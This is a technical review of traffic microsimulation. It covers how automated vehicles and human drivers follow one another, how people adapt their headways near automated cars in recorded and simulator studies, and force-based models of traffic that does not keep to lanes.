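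The Waymo vehicle's headways varied about as much as those of the human drivers, which weakens the assumption in CoEXist and many other studies that automated vehicles behave with perfect regularity. The headways of cars with ACC, by contrast, cluster around the settings their drivers can choose. The recordings come mostly from city streets, with only 3.5% from freeways, and never show one Waymo vehicle following another, so they provide little evidence about a motorway full of them.

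### Parameters from recorded trajectories

More recent studies fit one model to recordings of both human drivers and automated vehicles, so that differences between the two groups come from the data rather than the modeller's expectations. Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, fitted five parameters of a car-following model to 40 human drivers on an 800 m ring road and to ACC cars in ordinary traffic. Most human drivers responded more strongly to a speed difference than most ACC cars did. Most human drivers also had a standstill gap below 5 m, whereas some ACC cars had gaps of 15 to 20 m.

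Differences within each group could exceed the difference between the group averages. A simulation that models all automated vehicles as one typical vehicle and all human drivers as one typical driver would miss this variation. The human drivers were in an experiment on a circular track and the ACC cars were on real roads, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the setting.

Lyu and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, cutting recordings from several public datasets into more than ten million 4 s segments. They fitted the IDM separately for each combination of follower and leader, then trained a neural network on the fitted parameters to choose values for each simulated vehicle based on its speed, its headway and the type of vehicle ahead.

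With these parameters, automated vehicles lower the steady flow at 10 m/s and raise it at 20 and 30 m/s. In congestion on a simulated ring road, traffic of only automated vehicles had the lowest flow of all mixtures. A fixed headway cannot make the effect change from negative to positive as speed rises, because a vehicle that keeps a 0.6 s headway raises the flow at every speed.

The structure of the IDM offers a plausible explanation. The fitted automated vehicles generally have a longer desired headway than human drivers but also a higher desired speed. An IDM vehicle drops back as it nears its desired speed. In an illustrative case, a driver has a desired headway of 1.5 s and a desired speed of 120 km/h, and an automated vehicle has 1.8 s and 144 km/h. At 10 m/s the driver keeps a gap of 17 m and the automated vehicle 20 m. At 30 m/s the driver keeps 80 m and the automated vehicle 68 m.

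Four seconds of steady following contain very little information about how fast a vehicle would go on an empty road, so, as in the earlier example, several sets of parameters can fit the same recording equally well. Hu and colleagues excluded the desired speed from their comparison because speed limits might influence it. Lyu and colleagues interpret the parameters as values that reproduce the recorded movements in a particular environment, not as pure preferences. Their simulated vehicles still stayed close to the recordings, with gap errors of about 1.7 to 2.5 m in four test runs of 40 s.

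The two studies disagree on stability. Lyu and colleagues find that automated followers amplify slow disturbances more than human followers do in most conditions, whereas Hu and colleagues find the opposite for Waymo vehicles. A likely reason is that Lyu and colleagues' data on automated vehicles include commercial ACC as well as robotaxis, and the road tests showed that ACC readily amplifies disturbances.

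The order of the vehicles also matters. Grouped automated vehicles can use short headways more often, which is why clustering raised the flow in the steady calculation. In the simulations of Lyu and colleagues, however, grouping also let disturbances grow as they passed from one automated vehicle to the next. Once traffic became too dense, the flow fell more sharply, and slow-moving waves travelled backwards along the road and persisted.

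## Whether people drive differently near automated vehicles

The human drivers in a mixed-traffic simulation also need a rule, and most studies keep the one that fitted ordinary traffic before any automated vehicle joined it. In symbols, a human driver's acceleration is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = f(s, v, \Delta v;\ \theta), \qquad \theta \sim P$$

where $f$ is a car-following rule, $\theta$ the driver's parameters, such as the headway and standstill gap, and $P$ the spread of those parameters among drivers. The assumption is that $P$ stays the same at every penetration rate, behind every kind of vehicle and after every kind of experience. Simulated people can still respond to how an automated vehicle moves, because its braking changes the gap and the closing speed. They cannot trust it, fear it or take advantage of it.

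Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, found only two simulation studies that dropped the assumption that people drive the same way near automated vehicles. In one, simulated drivers kept 2.4 s behind an automated vehicle and 1.8 s behind a human driver. In the other, they left up to 10 m of extra distance. Neither study supported these numbers with measurements, and most measurements since then point to shorter gaps.

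People might respond to an automated vehicle directly ahead, to a traffic stream that contains many of them, or to their own recent experience of letting the car drive. A modeller would have to represent each effect differently, by making the human driver's parameters depend on the type of vehicle ahead, the share of automated vehicles in traffic, or the driver's recent use of automation.

### Meeting a single automated vehicle

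Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested how people respond to a single vehicle on a quiet 3 km road in the Netherlands. Eighteen participants drove their own cars and met the same test car both with and without features that made it look automated. The same professional drove it by hand in both cases. To look automated, the car carried a fake laser scanner and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel, where participants could not see his hands.

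As the test car approached at 40 km/h, each participant gave a hand signal at the last moment they would still pull out ahead of it. When the car was presented as automated, they accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of it and left a significantly shorter headway after overtaking it. The car was meant to be driven the same way in both conditions, so the difference probably comes from what participants believed about it. The gap measurement is weaker than the headway measurement because participants did not actually pull out.

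Drivers' beliefs about automated vehicles can also change how closely they follow them, in either direction. In a Chinese field test with ten drivers, which Soni and colleagues summarise, people who trusted automated vehicles followed one more closely than they followed an ordinary car, while sceptics stayed further back. The average change in following distance across both groups could be close to zero even if nearly every driver had changed theirs.

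Recorded traffic suggests that people also cut in more closely ahead of automated vehicles. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) found 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human drivers in Waymo's recordings. The median gap was 7.58 m ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 m ahead of human drivers. A difference remained when the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h (7.51 m against 9.25 m). However, gaps below 5 m were rarer ahead of the Waymo car, making up 9.1% of cut-ins against 14.4% for human drivers.

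These shorter gaps are less alarming than they seem because the car cutting in was typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, so the gap would widen by almost 2 m in the next second. For the Waymo car, the median gap at one moment of the lane change is 7.58 m, but the median of the smallest distance during the same manoeuvre is 12.1 m. This is impossible if both distances run from bumper to bumper. Both measures are shorter ahead of the Waymo car, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

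### Driving among many automated vehicles

In *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation*, De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij (2023) had participants drive the same simulated route three times, with none, half or all of the surrounding vehicles automated. The automated vehicles looked like any other car but kept shorter headways, reacted faster and kept to the speed limit. According to Reddy and colleagues, the participants' median headway was 2.09 s when none of the surrounding vehicles were automated, 1.70 s when half were and 1.35 s when all were.

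De Zwart and colleagues attribute the change in driving to "social contagion", meaning that people copy the driving around them. Trust in automation cannot be the cause, because participants could not tell which vehicles were automated. Steadier traffic might also explain some of the change, because a car that rarely changes speed is easier to follow closely.

Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022), in *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, found less consistent changes in another simulator experiment, where automated vehicles kept longer gaps than human drivers. Participants' average headway rose from 3.0 to 3.5 s on the main highway but fell from 2.3 to 1.3 s near on-ramps, where the right-hand lane was more crowded. More than 90% of participants changed their driving significantly, but not all in the same way. A model that shortened every driver's headway as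 the penetration rate rose would miss the increase on the main highway.

The effect can also be very small. Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles*, tested 51 drivers in a simulator with a lane reserved for groups of automated vehicles. Drivers in the lane beside it kept a headway only 0.058 s shorter than drivers in the lane furthest away, but they accepted noticeably shorter gaps when changing lanes, up to 12.7% shorter at on-ramps.

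### Taking over after a spell of automation

Louw, Goncalves and Torrao (2021), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, studied 32 drivers in a simulator. The participants drove manually, then the car followed another vehicle automatically at a headway of either 0.5 or 1.5 s, and then they took over again. In every manual drive after automation, they kept a significantly shorter headway than in the first drive. The reduction was greater after the 0.5 s setting and when there was a vehicle ahead at takeover. It made no difference whether they had been free to watch the road or busy with another task. They seemed unaware of the change and said they preferred longer headways while the car was driving.

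Practice may account for part of this, because the comparison drive always came first. In a later simulator experiment, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*) found that the average time gap shrank by 0.13 s with each successive drive, even though participants drove by hand throughout. Practice does not explain why the 0.5 s setting had the larger effect, unless that setting usually came later. It seems more likely that people partly kept to the gap they had become used to.

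### Why headways are shorter in recorded traffic

The largest body of evidence comes from automated test fleets, whose sensors also track the vehicles around them. Reddy and colleagues cite an analysis of Waymo recordings in which people kept a headway of 2.23 s behind a Waymo car and 2.38 s behind a human driver. Hu and colleagues found no significant difference between how people followed Waymo cars and how they followed human drivers, except that they left less space behind Waymo cars in congestion.

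Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*, attribute the contradiction to the small sample, which contained only 274 cases of a human driver following a Waymo car. They built a larger one from recordings by 20 automated cars that the ride-hailing company Lyft ran on a fixed route in Palo Alto, California. It has 29,449 cases of a human driver following an automated car and 42,892 of one human driver following another.

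Many researchers who find shorter headways in such data conclude that people drive differently when they follow an automated vehicle. *Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the Lyft data to test three other explanations, each of which could produce shorter headways even if no driver changed their habits.

One possible explanation is that the two groups were recorded in different traffic conditions. The IDM driver from the earlier examples has a steady headway of 1.90 s at 5 m/s and 1.71 s at 20 m/s. If 70% of the recordings behind human drivers are at the lower speed and 30% at the higher one, and the shares are reversed behind automated vehicles, the average headways are 1.84 s behind human drivers and 1.77 s behind automated vehicles. That difference of 0.07 s is about half the one in the Waymo data, even though the driver follows both kinds of vehicle in the same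 way.

Automated vehicles may also drive more smoothly than people. Speed fluctuations raise the average time headway even when the gap and the average speed stay the same. A follower who keeps a gap of 17 m at a steady 10 m/s has a headway of 1.70 s. At the same gap, the average headway is 1.77 s if the speed alternates between 8 and 12 m/s, and 2.02 s if it alternates between 6 and 14 m/s.

The remaining explanation is that human leaders differ from one another, whereas the cars of one fleet run similar software. If half the human leaders drive steadily at 10 m/s and the other half alternate between 6 and 14 m/s, their followers have an average headway of 1.86 s. The average would be 1.77 s if every leader alternated between 8 and 12 m/s, which is the same amount of fluctuation on average. Differences among leaders alone can therefore lengthen the average headway.

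Jiao and colleagues tested the explanations by simulation and by stratification, which compares headways only within groups of recordings made under similar conditions. In a simulation, a researcher can give every follower the same rule, so any difference in headway must come from the conditions or from how the leaders move. They found that all three mechanisms contribute to the shorter headways, and that uniform, steady driving by the leaders is important for making headways reliably shorter. This does not rule out some change in the drivers' behavior as well.

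A small field test supports the point about smoothness. Nine drivers followed a car that moved either like an automated vehicle or like a human driver, without being able to tell which. Reddy and colleagues report that the participants' speed was 18.8% less volatile when the car moved like an automated vehicle.

The cause of the shorter headway determines what a modeller needs to change. If the simulated automated vehicles drive smoothly, a fixed human model already reproduces some of the shorter headway. Also giving it a shorter preferred headway, copied from raw recordings, would count that part twice. If people follow more closely because they trust the vehicle, a fixed model does not reproduce the effect. Lyu and colleagues see a similar problem in their much larger collection of recordings, where automated vehicles drive fast partly because some of the data come from highways, so differences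 between vehicle types are partly differences between roads.

### Waymo and Lyft cars at junctions

At a junction, drivers have to work out who goes first. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, examined about 2,600 encounters at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. One of their measures was *post-encroachment time*, the time between the first vehicle leaving the point where the two paths meet and the second vehicle arriving there. The table gives the averages in seconds:

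| First vehicle, then second | Waymo data, crossing | Waymo data, merging | Lyft data, crossing | Lyft data, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 4.08 | 3.97 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| Automated, then human | 3.83 | 3.43 | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| Human, then automated | 5.33 | 4.73 | 7.35 | 7.08 |

People followed an automated Lyft car through the junction about a second sooner than they followed a human-driven car. The difference was smaller behind a Waymo car, and it was not statistically significant in crossing encounters. The automated vehicles, especially the Lyft cars, waited longer than human drivers did.

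Rahmani and colleagues also calculated the highest braking rate that the second vehicle in each encounter would have needed to stop before the meeting point. It averaged 0.69 to 0.89 m/s² for people behind an automated vehicle and 0.53 to 0.61 m/s² for people behind another person. The researchers suspect that drivers hesitate because they cannot tell whether the automated vehicle is going or waiting. These averages are well below the 1.5 m/s² of comfortable braking in the IDM example, so they suggest slightly later braking rather than near-crashes.

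A further measure, *time advantage*, compares when two vehicles should reach the point where their paths meet. If a Lyft car is 15 m from that point and a human driver 20 m, both at 5 m/s, the Lyft car should arrive a second earlier. If the human driver goes first anyway, the time advantage is negative. Negative values were more common with Lyft cars than with Waymo cars, and Rahmani and colleagues conclude that people took advantage of the Lyft cars' caution. Lyft cars also pulled away more gently than people, while Waymo cars pulled away much as people do.

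The order of arrival can reverse without human drivers becoming bolder. If the Lyft car slows down out of caution, it loses its lead, and a person driving as usual arrives first. The two datasets also come from different places, and their human drivers already differed when no automated vehicle was involved (4.08 against 4.68 s in crossing encounters). The comparison does support the view that the response depends on the make of the automated vehicle, whatever its cause, so a simulation should not use one response for all of them.

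### A car that only looks automated

Reddy and colleagues (2026) designed a simulator experiment to separate the effects of a vehicle's appearance from those of its movement. Each of the 47 participants followed a car along a 5.5 km single-lane road in four conditions. The car looked either ordinary or automated, and earlier on the route participants had met vehicles of the same appearance that drove either like people, with varying headways and slight speeding, or like automated vehicles, with constant headways and strict speeds. On the road used for measurements, the lead car had similar speed profiles in every condition, so any difference between conditions should come from what participants saw or had learned to expect.

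Reddy and colleagues fitted two models to each of 173 usable drives: the IDM, and a variant called IDM+ that applies only the more restrictive of the IDM's free-road and following terms. The automated appearance alone changed the fitted parameters as follows:

| Parameter | IDM | IDM+ |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill gap | −1.34 m | −1.56 m |
| Desired headway | −0.06 s (not significant) | +0.10 s (not significant) |
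| Desired speed | −6.4 km/h | −1.6 km/h (not significant) |

Only the standstill gap result holds in both models. The change in desired speed largely disappears with a different formula, and Reddy and colleagues warn that the desired-speed parameter may partly compensate for errors in the model. They also report that the median headway was 0.45 s shorter when the car looked automated and others like it had driven that way, but this difference was not statistically significant.

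A standstill gap 1.5 m shorter matters mainly in queues. At 30 m/s it would raise the flow by only about 3%, even if everyone followed an automated vehicle. The effect is also smaller than some others in the same experiment, in which drivers over 70 left a gap about 4 m longer than the youngest group did, and participants left about 2 m less in their second drive than in their first.

### Automated trucks near motorway ramps

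Chen and colleagues had 63 participants each drive 12.7 km of simulated motorway four times in a virtual-reality headset, with automated trucks making up 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the other vehicles. Participants spent 28.5% of their following time less than 1.5 s behind the vehicle ahead when the truck share was 20%, and 18.1% when it was 80%.

As the number of trucks rose, people spent less of their following time at gaps under 1.5 s, mainly because they were more often behind a truck rather than because they had become more cautious. Time behind a truck rose from 8% to 48% of all following time. People kept gaps under 1.5 s for 28% of the time they followed cars and 13% of the time they followed trucks, and neither share changed significantly as trucks were added.

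Chen and colleagues attribute the whole effect to this change of leaders, which slightly overstates their results. They estimate that each extra 10 percentage points of time behind a truck reduces short-gap driving by 1.6 points, so the 40-point rise accounts for about six points of the ten-point drop. The rest comes from small declines behind both kinds of vehicle, which with this sample could be due to chance or a modest change in behaviour.

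They then fitted the IDM to 487 stretches of close following. The desired headway was about 11% longer behind trucks than behind cars, but the uncertainty range included no difference, and a separate value for trucks did not improve predictions. People did follow trucks closely less often, spending 39% of their time behind trucks at gaps below 3 s, against 56% behind cars. A modeller would therefore do better to change the decisions that come before close following, such as overtaking or settling further back, than to multiply the headway by a truck factor.

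Differences between individuals were much larger than any of these effects. The steady time gap ranged from 1.0 s at the 10th percentile of drivers to 2.4 s at the 90th. Stable differences between people explained 52 to 61% of the variation in the main driving measures, while the share of trucks, the road layout and the order of the drives together explained 2 to 10%.

### What a fixed driver does to the result

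The earlier capacity calculation gives a sense of how much the assumption matters. Take its case in which half the vehicles are automated and use the short headway only behind one another. Only the behaviour of the human drivers changes from row to row:

| Headway of human drivers | Flow (vehicles per hour) | Gain over human drivers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s behind every vehicle (fixed driver) | 2,390 | 15% |
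| 0.15 s shorter behind automated vehicles, as in the Waymo recordings | 2,450 | 18% |
| 0.6 s longer behind automated vehicles, as one simulation study assumed | 2,170 | 4% |
| 0.39 s shorter behind every vehicle, as de Zwart and colleagues measured at 50% | 2,740 | 32% |

If people respond only to the vehicle directly ahead, the effect is limited, because only a quarter of the vehicles are people following an automated one. If they respond to traffic as a whole, the estimated gain more than doubles. The estimate in the last row is also the least certain, because it applies a reduction from a starting headway of 2.09 s to drivers who start at 1.5 s.

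The shorter headway would also reduce safety. In the earlier example of an emergency stop at 20 m/s, a driver with a headway of 1.5 s had 10.3 m to spare. Shortening that headway by 0.39 s would leave about 2 m. A study that assumes people drive the same way near automated vehicles would then underestimate the gain in flow and overestimate the margin for error.

### What simulators cannot settle

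Participants in these experiments respond to automated vehicles that drive the way the researchers assumed they would. De Zwart and colleagues had the vehicles keep short gaps, Aramrattana and colleagues had them keep long ones, and the results differed. Neither experiment can establish how people will respond to future driving software.

Simulators also distort drivers' sense of distance and danger. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people in virtual-reality headsets typically see distances as about three quarters of their modelled length, so a driver who wants a 30 m gap may leave 40 m. They also cite comparisons in which drivers braked less and responded more slowly in simulators than on the road. The form of a car-following model fitted in a simulator carries over to real traffic, but its parameter values do not. The difference in headway between two simulated conditions is therefore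 more reliable than either headway alone.

An experiment can even produce a difference in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues found longer gaps behind trucks, whereas earlier road studies found that people followed trucks and vans more closely than cars. Every truck in Chen's experiment was automated, so the researchers could not tell whether participants were responding to the trucks' size or to their automation.

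Long-term exposure to automated vehicles is the hardest thing to reproduce in a study. Sessions in Chen and colleagues' study lasted about 65 minutes, and most participants were young students. People who share the road with automated vehicles every day may become bolder as they learn how the vehicles yield, or may stop noticing them. Road recordings capture real danger and experienced drivers, but they don't show what a driver believed about the car ahead.

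## Force-based models for traffic that does not keep to lanes

The car-following rules described so far work only if it is clear which vehicle a driver is following, which on a motorway is the next vehicle in the same lane. *Self-Driven Particle Model for Mixed Traffic and Other Disordered Flows* (Kanagaraj and Treiber, 2018) describes disordered traffic, where this is less clear. Drivers may also follow a vehicle at a sideways offset, follow two vehicles at once from the gap between them, or squeeze past without any lane to change into.

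When two cars, each 1.7 m wide, stand side by side at a red light in the middle of 3.5 m lanes, the gap between them is 1.8 m. A motorcycle 0.6 m wide can ride through with 0.6 m to spare on each side. In a lane-based simulation, the motorcycle stops behind the nearest car instead, so an automated car changing lanes in the queue will never meet a motorcycle coming up beside it.

Some vehicles do not keep to lanes even in cities where cars do. *A Hybrid Microscopic Model for Multimodal Traffic with Empirical Observations* (Anagnostopoulos and Geroliminis, 2022) analyses drone recordings from central Athens, where a quarter of the recorded vehicles were motorcycles. On a three-lane road, the cars formed three clear bands and the motorcycles formed their own lanes in the spaces between them. Junctions and shared streets cause similar problems, because lane markings usually stop at the edge of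 a junction, and a shared street has none, since cars, cyclists and pedestrians use the same surface.

One way to simulate traffic without lanes is to divide the road into strips much narrower than a lane. Each vehicle occupies as many strips as its width requires, and its leader is the nearest vehicle ahead in any of them. *To Lane or Not to Lane?* (Mushfiq, Toha and colleagues, 2020) describes RoadBird, a simulator that uses this method, and reports results from street maps of Dhaka, Miami and Riyadh. In these simulations, traffic moved better without lanes on narrow roads with varied vehicles, and better with lanes on wide roads with similar vehicles. A simulation that wrongly assumes lanes can therefore make traffic look better or worse than it is.

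### The social force model

Force-based models drop the grid altogether. They come from research on pedestrians, and the best known is the *social force model*, which Helbing and Molnár published in 1995 in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*. A pedestrian in this model moves as if under the influence of forces, although the forces represent the person's own motives and nothing physically pushes anyone. The acceleration of pedestrian $\alpha$ is

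$$\frac{d\vec v_\alpha}{dt} = \frac{v^0_\alpha\,\vec e_\alpha - \vec v_\alpha}{\tau} + \sum_\beta \vec F_{\alpha\beta} + \sum_B \vec F_{\alpha B} + \sum_i \vec F_{\alpha i} + \text{random variation}$$

The first term pulls the pedestrian towards the goal. $v^0_\alpha$ is the desired speed, $\vec e_\alpha$ the direction of the next point on the route, $\vec v_\alpha$ the present velocity and $\tau$ the time scale on which the pedestrian corrects the difference between desired and present velocity, 0.5 s in Helbing and Molnár's simulations. Someone who wants to walk at 1.34 m/s accelerates at 2.7 m/s² from standing still and at 0.7 m/s² after reaching 1 m/s.

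The next two terms push the pedestrian away from every other pedestrian $\beta$ and from every wall or kerb $B$. The fourth pulls the pedestrian towards friends, street artists or shop windows $i$, and it fades as interest declines. The random part covers cases such as an obstacle that a person could pass equally well on the left or the right.

The push from a person who is standing still has the size

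$$F = \frac{2.1}{0.3}\,e^{-r/0.3} = 7\,e^{-r/0.3}\ \text{m/s}^2$$

where $r$ is the distance between the two people in metres. At 1 m the push is 0.25 m/s², and at 0.5 m it is 1.3 m/s², so halving the distance makes it five times as strong. At 2 m it is less than 0.01 m/s². The effect on walking speed is the push multiplied by $\tau$. At 1 m, a walker slows by about 0.12 m/s, which nobody would notice, and at 0.5 m by 0.66 m/s, about half of normal walking speed.

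Pedestrians leave more room around a moving neighbour to allow for that person's next steps. Helbing and Molnár therefore stretch the repulsive field around a moving person into an ellipse that, at average walking speed, covers the next 2.7 m. They also halve the effect of anything outside a pedestrian's 200° field of view.

The model produces lanes even though its equation has no term for them. When Helbing and Molnár simulated people walking in both directions on a walkway 10 m wide, the crowd formed about four lanes, and the number of lanes grew in proportion to the width. At a narrow door, the direction of passage alternated. Motorcycles in a queue behave similarly, which makes the model attractive for simulating traffic.

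### What has to change for a vehicle

The pedestrian push cannot stop a fast-moving agent. A push that depends only on position works like a hill, which an agent gets over if its kinetic energy per kilogram, $v^2/2$, exceeds the hill's height. Helbing and Molnár's hill is 2.1 m²/s² high, so any agent faster than $\sqrt{2 \times 2.1}$ = 2.05 m/s, or about 7 km/h, passes through a person standing in its path, even if it is only coasting. Stopping a car at 15 m/s would take a hill of 112.5 m²/s². If the formula's range parameter stayed at 0.3 m, the push would reach 375 m/s² at the top. The range therefore has to grow as well, and it has to depend on speed, because a car's braking distance quadruples when its speed doubles.

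Modellers represent vehicles as ellipses or rectangles because a circle large enough to contain a 4.5 m car would be 4.5 m wide and block most of the next lane. They also have to weaken the response to whatever is behind. A pedestrian in the original model speeds up a little when someone walks close behind, whereas car-following rules such as the IDM ignore the vehicle behind.

Cars cannot step sideways. The usual way to include this is the *kinematic single-track model*, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another:

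$$\dot x = v\cos\psi, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give the car's position, $\psi$ is its heading, $L$ is the distance between the axles and $\delta$ is the steering angle. A stationary car cannot turn, because $\dot\psi$ is zero when $v$ is zero. With 2.7 m between the axles and a maximum steering angle of 35°, the tightest possible curve has a radius of 3.9 m. If the forces add up to a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², a car moving at 5 m/s can achieve it by steering 6°. At 1 m/s, the car can reach only 0.26 m/s², and the simulation has to discard the rest.

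Two cars that approach a crossing at the same speed and distance repel each other equally, so both slow down and neither goes first. Modelling priority therefore requires an additional force that acts only on the driver who must give way.

Some researchers doubt that these repairs are enough. According to *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation* (2023), momentary forces cannot describe how an encounter unfolds over time, and they fit badly with structured roads and vehicle movement. *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (2025) objects that the models compute paths by adding up forces without explicitly representing the driver's decisions, which makes the models hard to interpret and of limited use for judging safety. The single-track model largely resolves the problem with vehicle movement, but the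 problem with decisions is harder to fix. When the pull forward and the push back nearly cancel, a force-based car creeps into the junction, whereas many real drivers would either go or wait.

Fitting the model to data is also difficult. An observer can measure an IDM headway on the road, but not the strength of a social force. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) adds that one parameter often affects several aspects of driving, and one aspect depends on several parameters. For example, a push of $3.9\,e^{-r/0.4}$ has the same strength at 0.7 m as Helbing and Molnár's $7\,e^{-r/0.3}$. At 0.5 m the values are 1.1 and 1.3 m/s², and at 1 m they are 0.32 and 0.25 m/s². The two are hard to distinguish using recordings in which most people pass at about 0.7 m.

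Most researchers therefore search for parameters with a *genetic algorithm*, which *Sub-Goal Social Force Model for Collective Pedestrian Motion Under Vehicle Influence* (2021) calls the most popular method. The algorithm starts with many random sets of parameters, then repeatedly keeps those that best reproduce the recordings, combines them and slightly alters them. It finds a set that fits, but other sets may also fit.

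### A car-following rule as a sum of forces

The IDM is already a force model along a single line. Its free-road term pulls the driver towards the desired speed, and its braking term pushes the driver back from the leader. In the earlier example, at 20 m/s and a gap of 34.3 m, both terms have a magnitude of 0.87 m/s² and cancel. The braking term depends on speed and closing speed as well as distance, so it avoids the problem with the hill.

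Kanagaraj and Treiber use this to extend car-following rules to the full width of the road. They split the rule into a free part and an interaction part, and weaken the interaction when the leader is off to one side:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a_{\text{free}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{int}}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(e^{-s_y/0.15},\ 1\right)$$

$s_y$ is the sideways clearance in metres between the two vehicles' edges. It is negative when one vehicle is partly behind the other, in which case $\alpha$ is 1 and the driver brakes exactly as in the original rule.

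The same interaction also makes the driver steer. It sets a desired sideways speed away from the leader:

$$w_0 = \lambda\,\tilde\alpha\,|a_{\text{int}}|$$

with $\lambda$ = 0.4 s. The factor $\tilde\alpha$ is 0 directly behind the leader, rises to 1 where the edges just clear each other, and then declines as $e^{-s_y/0.30}$. It declines more slowly than the braking because drivers would rather steer than brake. If the original rule gives a braking interaction of 4 m/s², the results are:

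| Position relative to the leader | Braking (m/s²) | Desired sideways speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly behind | 4.0 | 0 |
| Halfway out | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Edges just clear | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 m clear | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 m clear | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A motorcycle with 0.6 m of clearance on each side can therefore ride between two stationary cars almost without braking. The model also keeps every vehicle's path within about 11° of the direction of the road, so at 2 m/s a vehicle can move sideways at no more than 0.4 m/s. This limit is cruder than using the single-track model but serves the same purpose.

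Kanagaraj and Treiber base their steering rule on the lane-change model MOBIL, which compares a driver's acceleration in two lanes. Since their model has no lanes, they instead use the rate at which the acceleration changes across the road. They keep MOBIL's politeness factor, with a value of 0.2, to set how much the vehicles behind count. The model represents a red light as a stationary vehicle as wide as the road.

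In Kanagaraj and Treiber's model, a vehicle's steering depends on the summed influence of all its neighbours, but its braking depends only on the neighbour that requires the hardest braking. If three motorcycles ride side by side ahead of a lorry and each justifies braking at 1.5 m/s², the lorry brakes at 1.5 m/s², whereas the social force model would add the three and make it brake at 4.5 m/s².

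It is uncertain how many vehicles ahead should affect a driver. In *The Social Force Model and its Relation to the Kladek Formula* (2015), Kretz, Lohmiller and Schlaich of PTV Group, which makes Vissim, studied agents in single file. They multiplied the repulsive force from the second agent ahead by a factor $k$, that from the third by $k^2$, and so on. Setting $k$ to 1 gives the original social force model, while setting it to 0 leaves only the force from the nearest agent and reproduces Kladek's 1966 formula for speed and density on city streets. Fitting the curves by eye to experiments gave a $k$ of about 0.7 for cars, 0.2 for bicycles and 0 for pedestrians. They find this order odd because car drivers have the most restricted view past the vehicle ahead, and they warn that quite different values fit similarly well. The higher value for cars does, however, agree with the evidence that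 drivers in dense traffic look several cars ahead.

### How well the model matched traffic in Chennai

Kanagaraj and Treiber tested their model on video of a 12 m wide carriageway in Chennai, India. They used the enhanced IDM of Kesting and colleagues as the underlying rule, because drivers in disordered traffic cut in all the time. A genetic algorithm fitted the parameters to medium traffic. They then simulated congested traffic with the same parameters, changing only the starting positions and vehicle types:

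| | Medium traffic (fitted): recorded | Simulated | Congested traffic (test): recorded | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average travel time (s) | 7.24 | 6.16 | 12.82 | 13.41 |
| Standard deviation of travel time (s) | 3.02 | 3.90 | 7.28 | 5.95 |
| Vehicles entering per second | 2.79 | 2.42 | 1.87 | 1.79 |
| Vehicles leaving per second | 1.96 | 2.21 | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| Sideways shifts | 11 | 14 | 14 | 9 |

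A sideways shift is a movement of more than 1 m to one side that gives the vehicle a new leader. Kanagaraj and Treiber report that the fitted values are within 20% of the recorded ones, but in their own figures the standard deviation of travel time is 29% too high and the number of shifts is 27% too high. In the congested test, every value except the number of shifts is within 20% of the recorded one, which is encouraging because the model had not been fitted to that situation.

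An ordinary car-following rule cannot produce sideways shifts. The simulation did produce them, but they became less frequent in congestion, whereas drivers in Chennai shifted more often. Kanagaraj and Treiber suggest that real drivers become more aggressive or more cooperative in a jam. However, the counts are small and the simulation covered only 20 s on a 47 m test section, so chance could account for some of the difference. *Beyond Lanes* (2026) studies disordered traffic with more detailed data from high-resolution recordings.

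### Recorded paths at a junction in Aachen

Vehicles also spread out at junctions in cities where drivers otherwise keep to lanes. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) compares Vissim and SUMO with drone recordings of road users at junctions in Aachen, Germany, with the aim of simulating urban junctions for tests of automated vehicles.

In Vissim and SUMO, the modeller draws the routes and the vehicles follow them. The car-following rule affects when a vehicle reaches a point on its route, but not where it drives. Vissim's routes through a junction are smooth curves, whereas SUMO's are angular. At Bendplatz, a junction without traffic lights, recorded drivers who came from the same lane and made the same turn took visibly different lines. With fixed paths, two opposing cars always pass with the same clearance, but if two real drivers each cut the corner by half a metre,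 the clearance shrinks by a metre.

Weber and colleagues also rebuilt six individual scenes. In one, a car brakes for a pedestrian on a crossing and then turns right. Both programs reproduced the car's path well while it drove in the middle of its lane, but less well once it turned. Vissim came close to the recorded acceleration, but in SUMO the car braked in steps and made an emergency stop, partly because SUMO's version of Wiedemann's rule had only four possible acceleration values.

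They concluded that neither simulator could represent the variety of paths, and developed a social force model for vehicles. They extended an existing force-based traffic model with forces for priority rules at junctions without signals, and changed the forces that set the speed in curves, the interaction with pedestrians and cyclists, and the sideways movement within a lane. A kinematic single-track model turned the sum of forces into a movement that a car can make. They used a genetic algorithm to fit the parameters to the recordings from Bendplatz, while the recorded pedestrians and cyclists moved through the simulation.

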